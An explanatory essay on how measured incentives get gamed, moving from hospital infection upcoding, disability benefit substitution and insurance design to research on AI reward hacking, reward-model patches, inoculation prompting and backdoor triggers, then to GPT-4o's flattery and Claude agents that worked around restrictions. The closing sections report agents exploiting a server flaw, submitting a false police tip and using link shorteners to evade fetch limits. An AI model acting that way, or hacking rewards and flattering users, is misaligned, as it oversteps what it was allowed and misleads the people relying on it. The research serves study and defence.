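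Later infection figures don't settle whether the non-payment rule reduced infections. *Prevention of Catheter-Related Infections and Complications* reports that US central-line infections fell by 44% between 2008 and 2016, following several infection control measures, and then rose by 24% between 2019 and 2020. *Searching for management approaches to reduce HAI transmission (SMART)* reports that catheter-related urinary infections rose by 6% between 2012 and 2013. The rule was in force throughout. The early part of the fall in central-line infections continued a trend that had begun before the rule, so the central-line figures up to 2016 could overstate the rule's effect if taken alone.

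### Infections recorded as present on admission

A hospital can keep the extra payment by recording that the patient arrived with the infection, even if it prevents no infections. An infection generally counts as present on admission if the hospital detects it within about 48 hours. Like the courier in the two-action model, the hospital can do the useful work or raise the measure another way.

Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for this kind of relabelling in a 5% sample of Medicare patients. They couldn't compare claims from before and after October 2008, because the earlier claims didn't distinguish between the two kinds of infection. Instead they compared states. Eight states, including New York and Florida, had already required hospitals to report medical mishaps in detail, for instance with the patient's record number and the cause.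 False reports should be easier to catch there. The raw counts for 2009 and 2010 give these rates:

| Catheter infections per 1,000 stays | Eight strict states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as present on admission | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Recorded as caught in hospital | 0.86 | 0.78 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, hospitals in the strict states recorded 1.21 fewer infections per 1,000 stays as present on admission and 0.52 more as caught in hospital.

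This pattern is hard to explain without misreporting. If patients in the other states were more prone to infection, both rates should be higher there. The strict states don't seem to have worse hospitals either, since their death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia were lower. A state might have adopted strict reporting because its hospitals had an infection problem, so the researchers also used measures of taxation and labour regulation to predict which states would be strict. Hospitals in the states predicted to be strict still reported more infections as acquired in their care.

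Bastani and colleagues estimated that 10,817 infections a year were relabelled, or 18.5% of the 58,520 infections that hospitals in the other states recorded as present on admission. For this estimate, they had to assume that they had fully adjusted for patients' risks.

That percentage would understate the problem. Scaled up from the sample, the same hospitals reported causing only about 5,380 of these infections a year. If the estimate is right, they relabelled about two-thirds of the hospital-caused infections they recorded.

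But the gap between the states in infections recorded as present on admission is more than twice the gap in infections recorded as hospital-caused. If relabelling were the only difference, the gaps would be equal, because every extra infection recorded as present on admission would be missing from the hospital-caused total. Hospitals in the other states may actually cause more infections, which would partly offset the drop in their hospital-caused total from relabelling. Or their patients may arrive with more infections than the adjustment allows for, in which case 10,817 is too high.

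The cost to Medicare is even less certain. The central estimate is about $200 million a year. Of that, $173 million comes from only 1,561 central-line infections, and the 95% range for that part is $2.2 million to $989 million.

Manual reviews of medical records have produced conflicting results on how common misreporting is. Reviewers at the University of Michigan examined 80 records of catheter-related urinary infections and found that coders had wrongly listed 18 as present on admission. A federal review of a few hundred records from around the country found very little misreporting. Both samples are small for such a rare event.

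Misreporting can also be accidental. Staff at one hospital told Bastani and colleagues that the people who code claims have no medical training and rely on doctors' notes, which are often incomplete. Some billing software fills in the better-paid diagnosis by default. The comparison is between states, so it can't show how much of the misreporting Medicare's rule caused, and sloppy coding may be much older than the rule. Whatever the reason, a hospital that wrongly records an infection as present on admission still gets paid for it.

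Hospitals also change their coding when much more money is involved. RAND researchers estimated that changes in coding since 2011 were associated with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, according to Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue*. That figure covers general billing, not the infection rule, but it makes it more plausible that hospitals would also code around a penalty.

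Relabelling therefore probably weakened Medicare's rule, particularly in states with little checking. But the small sums at stake could alone explain why infections didn't fall faster. In October 2014, Medicare added a penalty for hospitals with high rates of hospital-acquired conditions. Bastani and colleagues warn that heavier penalties may encourage more misreporting and punish honest hospitals. They recommend auditing hospitals that report an unusually high ratio of infections present on admission to infections acquired in the hospital.

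Requiring reports wasn't enough by itself. States with any reporting system showed no statistically significant difference from states with none. The details that let someone trace a particular patient seemed to matter most.

### Disability benefits and the relabelled share

Researchers had to infer what hospitals had relabelled under Medicare's rule. They could measure the effects of a Dutch reform more directly, because government records covered both the benefit people lost and the other money they received.

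In the Netherlands, disability insurance replaces part of a worker's lost earnings. Officials list the jobs a claimant can still do and compare the pay for the best-paid ones with the claimant's old wage. In 1993 the government tightened the rules, allowing officials to count jobs far below the claimant's level of education, search a larger area, and base the calculation on three jobs instead of five. As a result, many people were rated less disabled even though their health had not changed.

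The government planned to re-examine everyone aged 50 or under, but in November 1996 parliament decided that people who had been 45 or older on 1 August 1993 would stay under the old rules. Someone who turned 45 in July 1993 therefore faced an easier test than someone who turned 45 that September.

*Social Support Substitution and the Earnings Rebound* (Borghans, Gielen and Luttmer, 2014) compared 84,185 claimants who fell within two and a half years on either side of this cutoff. By 1999 the stricter test had cut the average disability benefit at the cutoff by €1,076 a year, or about 10%. Income from other benefits rose by €305 and earnings by €624.

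The relabelled share follows from a simple division:

relabelled share = rise in other benefits ÷ fall in the original benefit

The ratio here is 305 ÷ 1,076, or 28%. After adjusting for personal characteristics, Borghans and colleagues estimate it at 30%. They also followed the same people until 2005.

| What replaced each euro of lost disability benefit | 1999 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Other benefits | €0.30 | €0.14 |
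| A new disability claim | €0.01 | €0.06 |
| Earnings | €0.62 | €0.71 |

Most of the early increase in other benefits came from unemployment insurance. Those payments run out, which explains much of the later fall. Some people also returned to disability insurance with a new claim. With those claims included, the relabelled share fell from about 31% to 20%. Ending the study in 1999 would have overestimated the lasting share, and ignoring new claims would have underestimated it.

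People whom officials had classed as fully disabled replaced 49 cents of each lost euro with other benefits, compared with 12 cents for those classed as partly disabled. Even the fully disabled group replaced 52 cents with earnings, although they had been claiming for more than a decade on average. This is strong evidence of moral hazard, since many of them could evidently earn more when the benefit fell.

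Some may already have been working and just started to declare their earnings. That is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because 80% of it came from wages, which are hard to hide from the Dutch authorities, and only 20% from self-employment.

Treating the whole relabelled share as abuse would be unfair. Someone whom officials consider fit for work but who can't find a job is unemployed, and unemployment insurance exists for people in that position. Some payments also rise automatically when another benefit falls, and caseworkers may have pointed people towards other programmes.

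Even with this substitution, the stricter test saved the government more than the benefit cut alone. Each €1,000 cut in benefits saved about €600 after tax. Spending on other benefits rose by €181, but claimants and their partners earned more and paid an extra €318 in tax, bringing the total saving to €737.

The stricter test lowered the disability rating of only about 13% of the sample, so those people lost far more than the average of €1,076. It also raised the share of people living on less than half their old earnings by 1.6 percentage points, from about 10%. The Dutch economy was booming in the late 1990s, which made it easier to find work, but the earnings effect lasted through the recession that followed.

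Other reforms had different results. Borghans and colleagues cite a Swedish reform that closed disability insurance as a route to early retirement for people aged 60 to 64. Over the next two or three years, this group took up other benefits and did not work more. An Austrian reform affecting men aged 55 and 56 increased their employment, but also their use of unemployment insurance and sick leave. How much people shift to other benefits after losing one seems to depend heavily on whether they have a realistic chance of a job.

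### Suicide exclusions in life insurance

Life insurers usually refuse to pay if a policyholder dies by suicide soon after buying the policy. The exclusion lasts one year in Belgium, two in Greece and the Philippines, and three in Japan, according to BusinessMirror's *Life insurance and suicide*. The insurable interest requirement can't replace this exclusion, because people can always insure their own lives.

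The clause is meant to stop people from buying cover when they already intend to end their lives. Economists call this adverse selection, since the insurance attracts the people most likely to claim. A short exclusion can do little about moral hazard, which would arise if someone bought a policy for ordinary reasons, fell into despair years later, and was influenced by the thought that their family would receive money.

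Life insurance in Australia commonly excludes suicide for the first 13 months. Insured people had significantly fewer suicides during this period and more in the two years afterwards. Accidental deaths didn't rise significantly during the exclusion, which is some evidence that not many people disguised suicides as accidents to protect the payout. However, accidental deaths are rare enough that a small effect could go unnoticed.

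The timing fits adverse selection, because people who bought cover while planning suicide would have a reason to wait until the exclusion ended. But health checks could produce a similar pattern. Insurers ask about health before they sell a policy, so new customers tend to be healthier than average. This advantage fades over time, so suicides would be rarer in the first year even without an exclusion. A temporary peak just after the exclusion ends would be stronger evidence that people had waited, while a lasting increase could come from moral hazard or from the fading effect of health checks.

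Suicide rates were also higher among Australians with larger life insurance policies. People who already intend to die may choose more cover, or a large payout may influence people who bought their policy years earlier for other reasons. Debt could also lead people both to buy more cover and to despair.

Yip and Chen (2014) found a similar pattern in Hong Kong, where suicide risk was higher than usual after the normal 12-month exclusion ended. They also linked an increase in suicides among insured people to policies with no exclusion. The second finding comes closer to testing the exclusion itself, but customers can choose between policies, and those at risk may prefer one without an exclusion. Claims on such policies could therefore rise even if the total number of suicides stayed the same.

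A better test would follow everyone insured under the old and new exclusion periods after a change in the law. If a longer exclusion only delayed deaths, the peak would move to the new end date and stay the same size. If some people recovered while they waited, the peak would shrink. A smaller peak would be a strong argument for longer exclusions, because suicidal crises often pass.

Insurers have to weigh this against the loss to bereaved families when the money had nothing to do with the death. The Hong Kong insurer Bowtie relaxed its suicide exclusion without raising premiums and later changed it again. It said its reason was not financial, since suicides made up only a small portion of life insurance claims.

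### Paying on something the farmer cannot change

Index insurance, such as the farmer's rainfall policy, needs no exclusion because the insured person can't influence the outcome that triggers payment. Other policies pay when a whole region's average yield falls, which each farmer can influence slightly.

Suppose such a policy pays $10 for each percentage point by which the regional yield falls below normal. In a region of 500 equal farms, a farmer who abandons the entire crop lowers the average by only 0.2 points, and so loses a harvest to collect $2 on a policy. Someone who owns a quarter of the land could lower the average by 25 points and collect $250 on every policy, so the insurer would have to limit how many policies that owner could buy.

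Field experiments suggest that rainfall insurance leads farmers to take more risk, though not to become careless. Dean Karlan, Robert Osei, Isaac Osei-Akoto and Christopher Udry (2014) offered it to farmers in northern Ghana and found that insured farmers spent more on their farms. Shawn Cole, Xavier Giné and James Vickery (2017) found that insured farmers in India moved towards cash crops, which earn more on average but are more vulnerable to drought. The added risk didn't raise the insurer's costs, because payouts depended on rainfall, which the farmers couldn't affect.

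The drawback is basis risk, the gap between what the index pays and what the farmer actually loses. Rain may fall at the weather station and miss a farm ten kilometres away, or pests may destroy the crop in a wet year. If crop failures and payouts are equally frequent, the gap is easy to calculate:

share of failures with no payout = (1 − correlation) × (1 − frequency of failure)

For a crop that fails one year in five, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 8% of failures without a payout, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 40%.

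Basis risk can leave a farmer worse off than with no insurance. If a failed crop costs $1,000 and the premium is $240, the farmer loses $1,240 when the crop fails and the index doesn't trigger a payout. A poor family that could barely survive losing $1,000 may sensibly refuse the policy, even if it pays out fairly on average.

Nathaniel Jensen, Christopher Barrett and Andrew Mude (2016) compared herders' losses in northern Kenya with the payouts from a livestock insurance policy based on satellite images of vegetation. On average, insured herders still carried about two-thirds of their original risk from large losses, mainly because many animals died for reasons that didn't affect the whole area.

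An insurer can reduce basis risk by using a smaller region, where the average yield is closer to each farmer's own. But this also gives each farmer more influence over the payout. In a region of ten equal farms, a farmer who abandons a crop lowers the average by 10 points instead of 0.2 and collects $100 on each policy instead of $2.

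## Experiments on AI training: what happens when a harm is taken out of the reward

Rainfall insurance works because farmers can't change the rain, but an AI system in training can usually change the measure that sets its reward. A more capable system has more ways to do so.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) showed that rewarding average speed made commutes longer in the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. The trained policy controlled cars entering a highway from a ramp. Small neural networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other traffic, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp.

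An example with invented figures shows why that earns a higher reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 travel at 45 km/h. If they stop, the other 20 can travel at 50 km/h, and the average over all 22 rises to 45.5 km/h. The average rises because the 20 cars gain more speed in total than the two lose, even though the passengers in those two never get home.

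Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in four simulators, including one of a pandemic and one of a patient with diabetes. As policies became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size. Proxy and true reward were still positively correlated after training in every case the researchers checked except average speed on the merging road. A positive correlation therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, but a high one is reassuring because the most highly correlated pairs didn't lead to it.

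Training can produce a bad result even when the reward correlates with a good one, because the correlation describes typical behaviour, while training favours the behaviour that scores highest. Among ordinary restaurants, a longer queue probably goes with better food. But an owner who wanted only a long queue could get one by sacking half the cooks, which would slow the service without improving the food.

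### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation between two rewards under the base policy, counting each situation and action in proportion to how often it occurs:

r = average of (proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation × (true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation

An "r-correlated proxy" may differ from the true reward by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches, so r-correlation is a much looser standard than unhackability. For example, average speed can be a good proxy when humans are driving, because they hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, but a very bad one for a policy that stops there indefinitely.

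This suggests penalising a policy for departing from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the result, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures the departure. It grows quickly when the trained policy often does something that the base policy rarely did. If an action becomes twice as common, going from 25% of the time to 50%, χ² is 0.33. If it goes from 1% to 50%, χ² is about 24. (Both figures assume that the rest of the behaviour shrinks in proportion.)

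With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees an improvement in the first case once the proxy has risen by 0.35 standard deviations. In the second case, the proxy would have to rise by nearly three standard deviations. Training can still help without the guarantee, but the developer has less reason to expect an improvement.

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty based on KL divergence, which compares how likely two policies are to take each action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that developers should also compare the situations the policies reach. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, but the small differences added up and took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

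They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | Best χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
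| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone always produced a worse policy than the base policy, and the χ² penalty always prevented this. Training with the penalty also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 16% in the pandemic. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and keeping a policy near familiar behaviour can't provide information about a cost that the reward omits.

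These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A developer who uses a proxy usually doesn't know the true reward. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself only a larger model's score, and the researchers found that enough training could exploit that score too.

A large advantage of the method over a harm exclusion rule is that nobody has to name the harm. It also needs no causal diagram, unlike path-specific objectives. But it protects only against new harms. If the base policy occasionally deceives users, the trained policy can keep deceiving them at the same rate without penalty.

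### Training against the worst reward that fits

Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For each policy, they can calculate that worst case directly:

worst-case gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

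For the action that became twice as common, if r is 0.8 and the proxy rose by half a standard deviation, this formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 under the earlier bound.

In the same five settings, the new method had better worst-case results than the χ² penalty and stayed competitive on the true reward. This is partly expected, because the researchers scored the policies on the quantity that the new method maximises. A more independent test used 1,000 random weightings of the reward's components at each of several correlations. In that test, the new method had a higher average and a lower variance over a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

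Some of the improvement came from longer training of a second network, which both methods use to estimate how far the policy has strayed from the base policy. The original version of the χ² method trained this network too little, and its policies still reached situations the base policy never had. When Liu and colleagues trained the network for longer, the older method improved too. The extra training takes more computing time, though, and detecting very rare situations remained a problem.

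The developer also has to guess r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Too high a guess weakens the protection, and too low a guess can make the policy so cautious that it does little useful work.

To limit the caution, they tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Training then has to guard only against unfavourable weights, and the developer can see from the worst weights which features are most open to exploitation. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the list. The assumption is safe for developers who already know every relevant harm, but they are also the ones who need the least help.

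### Removing the reward for long answers

Chatbot developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model, a separate AI model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Its score becomes the proxy reward. Reward models tend to pick up features that merely accompany good answers, and length is the best-known example. Developers respond by subtracting a length penalty from the score. This resembles a harm exclusion rule because it stops rewarding one feature but still rewards others that correlate with it.

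In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with no length penalty or with a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They repeated each version four times from different random starting points.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
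| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the training a success. But on open questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Training without the penalty left both figures close to those of the original model, so the penalty caused the change.

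Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" saves tokens and tends to raise the reward model's score.

The figures fit that account only in part. Stated confidence rose by just 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, and most of the fall in accuracy came with the heavier penalty. Perhaps the model answered more carelessly when each extra word reduced its reward. An experiment that also removed the reward for confidence could help separate the explanations. The size of the fall is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

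Penalising length might also have increased flattery. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. In the training experiment, however, there was no clear trend in how often the model gave in to a user who objected. Training doesn't always increase a behaviour that is correlated with what it rewards.

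### Patches that worked, and one that didn't

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) edited reward models' internal representations of answers, which are long lists of numbers. To find the part that reflects length, they averaged these numbers over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference. They then removed that component from each representation before the model scored the answer.

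Of the five reward models tested, the oldest preferred long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had tried to train out the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

The edit reduced both faults. The researchers then had an AI model write 64 answers to each question and let the reward model pick the best, a procedure called best-of-N selection. On school mathematics, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

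A similar edit reduced reward models' bias against answers that express uncertainty. Before the edit, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

Editing the models' preference for high stated confidence was harder to get right. In one model, removing the component completely raised the correlation between its preferred confidence level and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much lowered it to nearly zero. In another, complete removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, evidently because that model's preference for confidence contained useful information about whether it was right.

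The edit did not work well on sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Fein and colleagues tested each reward model only on questions it could answer correctly on its own. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models still scored agreement higher between 24% and 63% of the time. The edit couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Users are often right, so their suggestions are useful evidence of which answer is correct.

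Other methods may do better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports success on a test in which the wrong answers flattered the user, but the test measured the reward model's accuracy, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on its scores. To correct for length, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and unearned reward instead of assuming a straight line. It reports improvements on several benchmarks, in best-of-N selection and after training a model on the corrected preferences.

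### How a patch can pass its test and still fail

Developers usually test a patched reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful patch from one that moves the problem or overcorrects. Their proof uses four cases with the same reward model, patch and test answers, and the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The cases differ only in the chatbot about to be trained. The patch succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, moves the problem in the third and overcorrects in the fourth, but the test scores are identical in all four.

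The reason is that training produces new answers, and a fixed test can miss gains from answers that nobody has written yet.

Lamparth and colleagues found a practical example when they retested a published method of correcting reward for answer length. Across all questions together, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot earns reward one question at a time, and among answers to the same question, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter ones. In three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points under best-of-N selection.

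A developer can detect such failures by training a model or selecting answers with both the original and the patched reward, then comparing the results on true quality and on features the patch didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such patches and found that none reported all of this. Twelve reported better results after training or selection but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. These five included the edit by Fein and colleagues, which improved quality for four of the five reward models.

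The other patches did not necessarily fail, and fixed tests are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed test correlated at 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and at 0.61 with results after training. A developer choosing between reward models would be unwise to ignore such a test. But even the fuller comparison covers only the features that somebody thought to measure.

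The gap also appears outside reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, safety training appeared to work on prompts like those used in the training, but the model was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues caution that passing evaluations can't rule out a subtler version of the same failure. Penalising the visible signs of a forbidden plan can also teach a model to hide the plan.

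### Telling the model that the bad behaviour is allowed

Relabelling bad behaviour in an AI model's training data can do some good, because the label affects what else the model learns. By contrast, a hospital that relabels an infection keeps its payment without helping the patient.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example answers. They left the answers unchanged, but where an answer showed the unwanted behaviour, they added an instruction asking for it. They removed the instruction when they tested the model.

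In a simple demonstration, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When each example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. In another version, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

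Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it behave badly in many other ways. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humanity. They used examples of insecure code, of reward hacking, and of odd but harmless tastes in art and music. All three caused some broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost completely prevented it.

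Models trained on insecure code with the added instruction still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. The instruction had described general malice, and the models did not learn that from the training. A developer who used such an instruction against reward hacking might get a model that still cheats on its tasks but doesn't become malicious in general. That would be an improvement, but the cheating would still be a problem for anyone relying on the model's work.

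Tan and colleagues suggest that the method works by making the training examples less surprising. A model that has just read that it always speaks Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training does little to change its general habits. Several experiments support this. An instruction of similar length and style that didn't mention the fault didn't protect the model. "You are Alice" kept the model from learning to write in capitals only after the researchers had taught it that Alice writes in capitals.

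The method can protect against a fault even when the developer doesn't know what triggers it. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a secret trigger and 6,000 secure programs without it. They largely stopped the trigger from causing misalignment by telling the model that it was malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". This instruction didn't identify the trigger or the affected examples.

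All this concerns imitation, where the model copies examples and earns no reward. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites 2025 work by Azarbal and colleagues that added such instructions during reward-based training and found less reward hacking. In that kind of training, a hack can still earn its full reward, so the gain still available from hacking is unchanged. The instructions change whether the model later hacks without being told that it may.

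### Choosing the instruction, and what brings the behaviour back

An instruction can't account for unwanted behaviour that it doesn't produce. Wichers and colleagues tested this in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by measuring how strongly each instruction produced the behaviour before training and how well it protected the model afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 in one setting but only 0.57 for reward hacking and for one kind of sycophancy. A correlation of 0.57 means that the strength of the behaviour before training explains about a third of the variation in protection. Three instructions produced a great deal of sycophancy but still gave poor protection. Anthropic also reports in its post that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

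*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because safety training had taught the original model to refuse harmful requests. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers had more success by asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". They propose replacing instructions with adapters, small trainable additions to a model.

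A more serious limit is that the unwanted behaviour may come back when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model an invented word for a kind of quarantine and used it in the training instructions. On questions like those in training, the model later gave misaligned answers 21% of the time without any cue. Mentioning a sandbox raised the rate to 38%, a simulation to 43% and the quarantine word to 51%. Telling the model that it was not in quarantine often brought the behaviour back too.

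Tan and colleagues found that after training with the instruction about malice, the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misalignment, even though the prompt hadn't appeared in training and didn't ask for broadly misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similar wording did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in one family of models.

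*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that can bring the behaviour back. It adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, and pairs clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the instruction. The model is therefore trained on good behaviour alongside wording that might otherwise trigger the bad behaviour. The developer has to know which examples are clean, which is harder with unnoticed reward hacks.

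### What small models can show about large ones

Llama-3.2-3B is much smaller than the models companies now sell, and Spanish capitals are not a selling point for those models. For some purposes, these differences don't matter. One small model that becomes less accurate under a length penalty is enough to refute the idea that removing one feature from a reward changes nothing else. The proofs about χ² and fixed tests apply to models of any size that meet their assumptions.

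The size or absence of an effect is much less likely to carry over. In the highway simulator, a developer who tested only small networks would have approved average speed as a reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each new policy with a trusted one. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

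More capable models aren't always worse. In an Atari game where training rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also got higher game scores, which were the true reward. Fein and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger reward model from the same family, with the same kind of training. The smaller agreed with users' wrong answers 43% of the time and the larger 24%. But a model from another developer, about as large as the larger one, did so 58% of the time, so training matters as well as size.

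Researchers have tested inoculation prompting on both large and small models, with similar main results but different side effects. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to use capitals, but not Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Tests on the small model alone would have missed this side effect.

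## Deployed AI: chat assistants, ranked feeds and pricing software

OpenAI missed a side effect on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

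The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, discourages flattery. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a flattering answer could still earn reward by winning their approval.

An older, primary reward had kept flattery in check, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its influence. As that influence weakens, a model can start to flatter suddenly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval gives them 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than 40% of the total. If three changes each move 15% of the weight to approval, the honest answer still scores higher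 after any two of them but not after all three, so a developer who tested each change separately would miss the problem.

In the real case, OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward alongside other changes, including better use of the model's memory of users and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the thumbs-up reward, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery that reward caused.

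Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, and a company can't tell from those ratings alone whether they are misleading. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

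OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for flattery before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

Those promises make it more likely that OpenAI will catch a flattering model, but they don't stop flattery from earning approval. Dropping user ratings would lose useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Researchers who edited reward models had the same problem with agreement.

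When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on its own test, which used prompts designed to provoke them. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also rated flattering answers as better, so a developer that rewards approval still has to work against flattery in every new model.

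### Working around a restriction

An AI agent can earn approval by finishing a task, not only by pleasing someone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of cases in which its Claude models took actions they should not have on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

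According to the Associated Press report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026), most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The shortened links are an example of relabelling, because restricting some web addresses does little if the same page is available at another address.

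In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. This was a success for someone who wanted only a completed example. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

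Training that rewards finished tasks may well have caused these incidents, but a list of them can't establish that or show how often Claude correctly stops at a restriction. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

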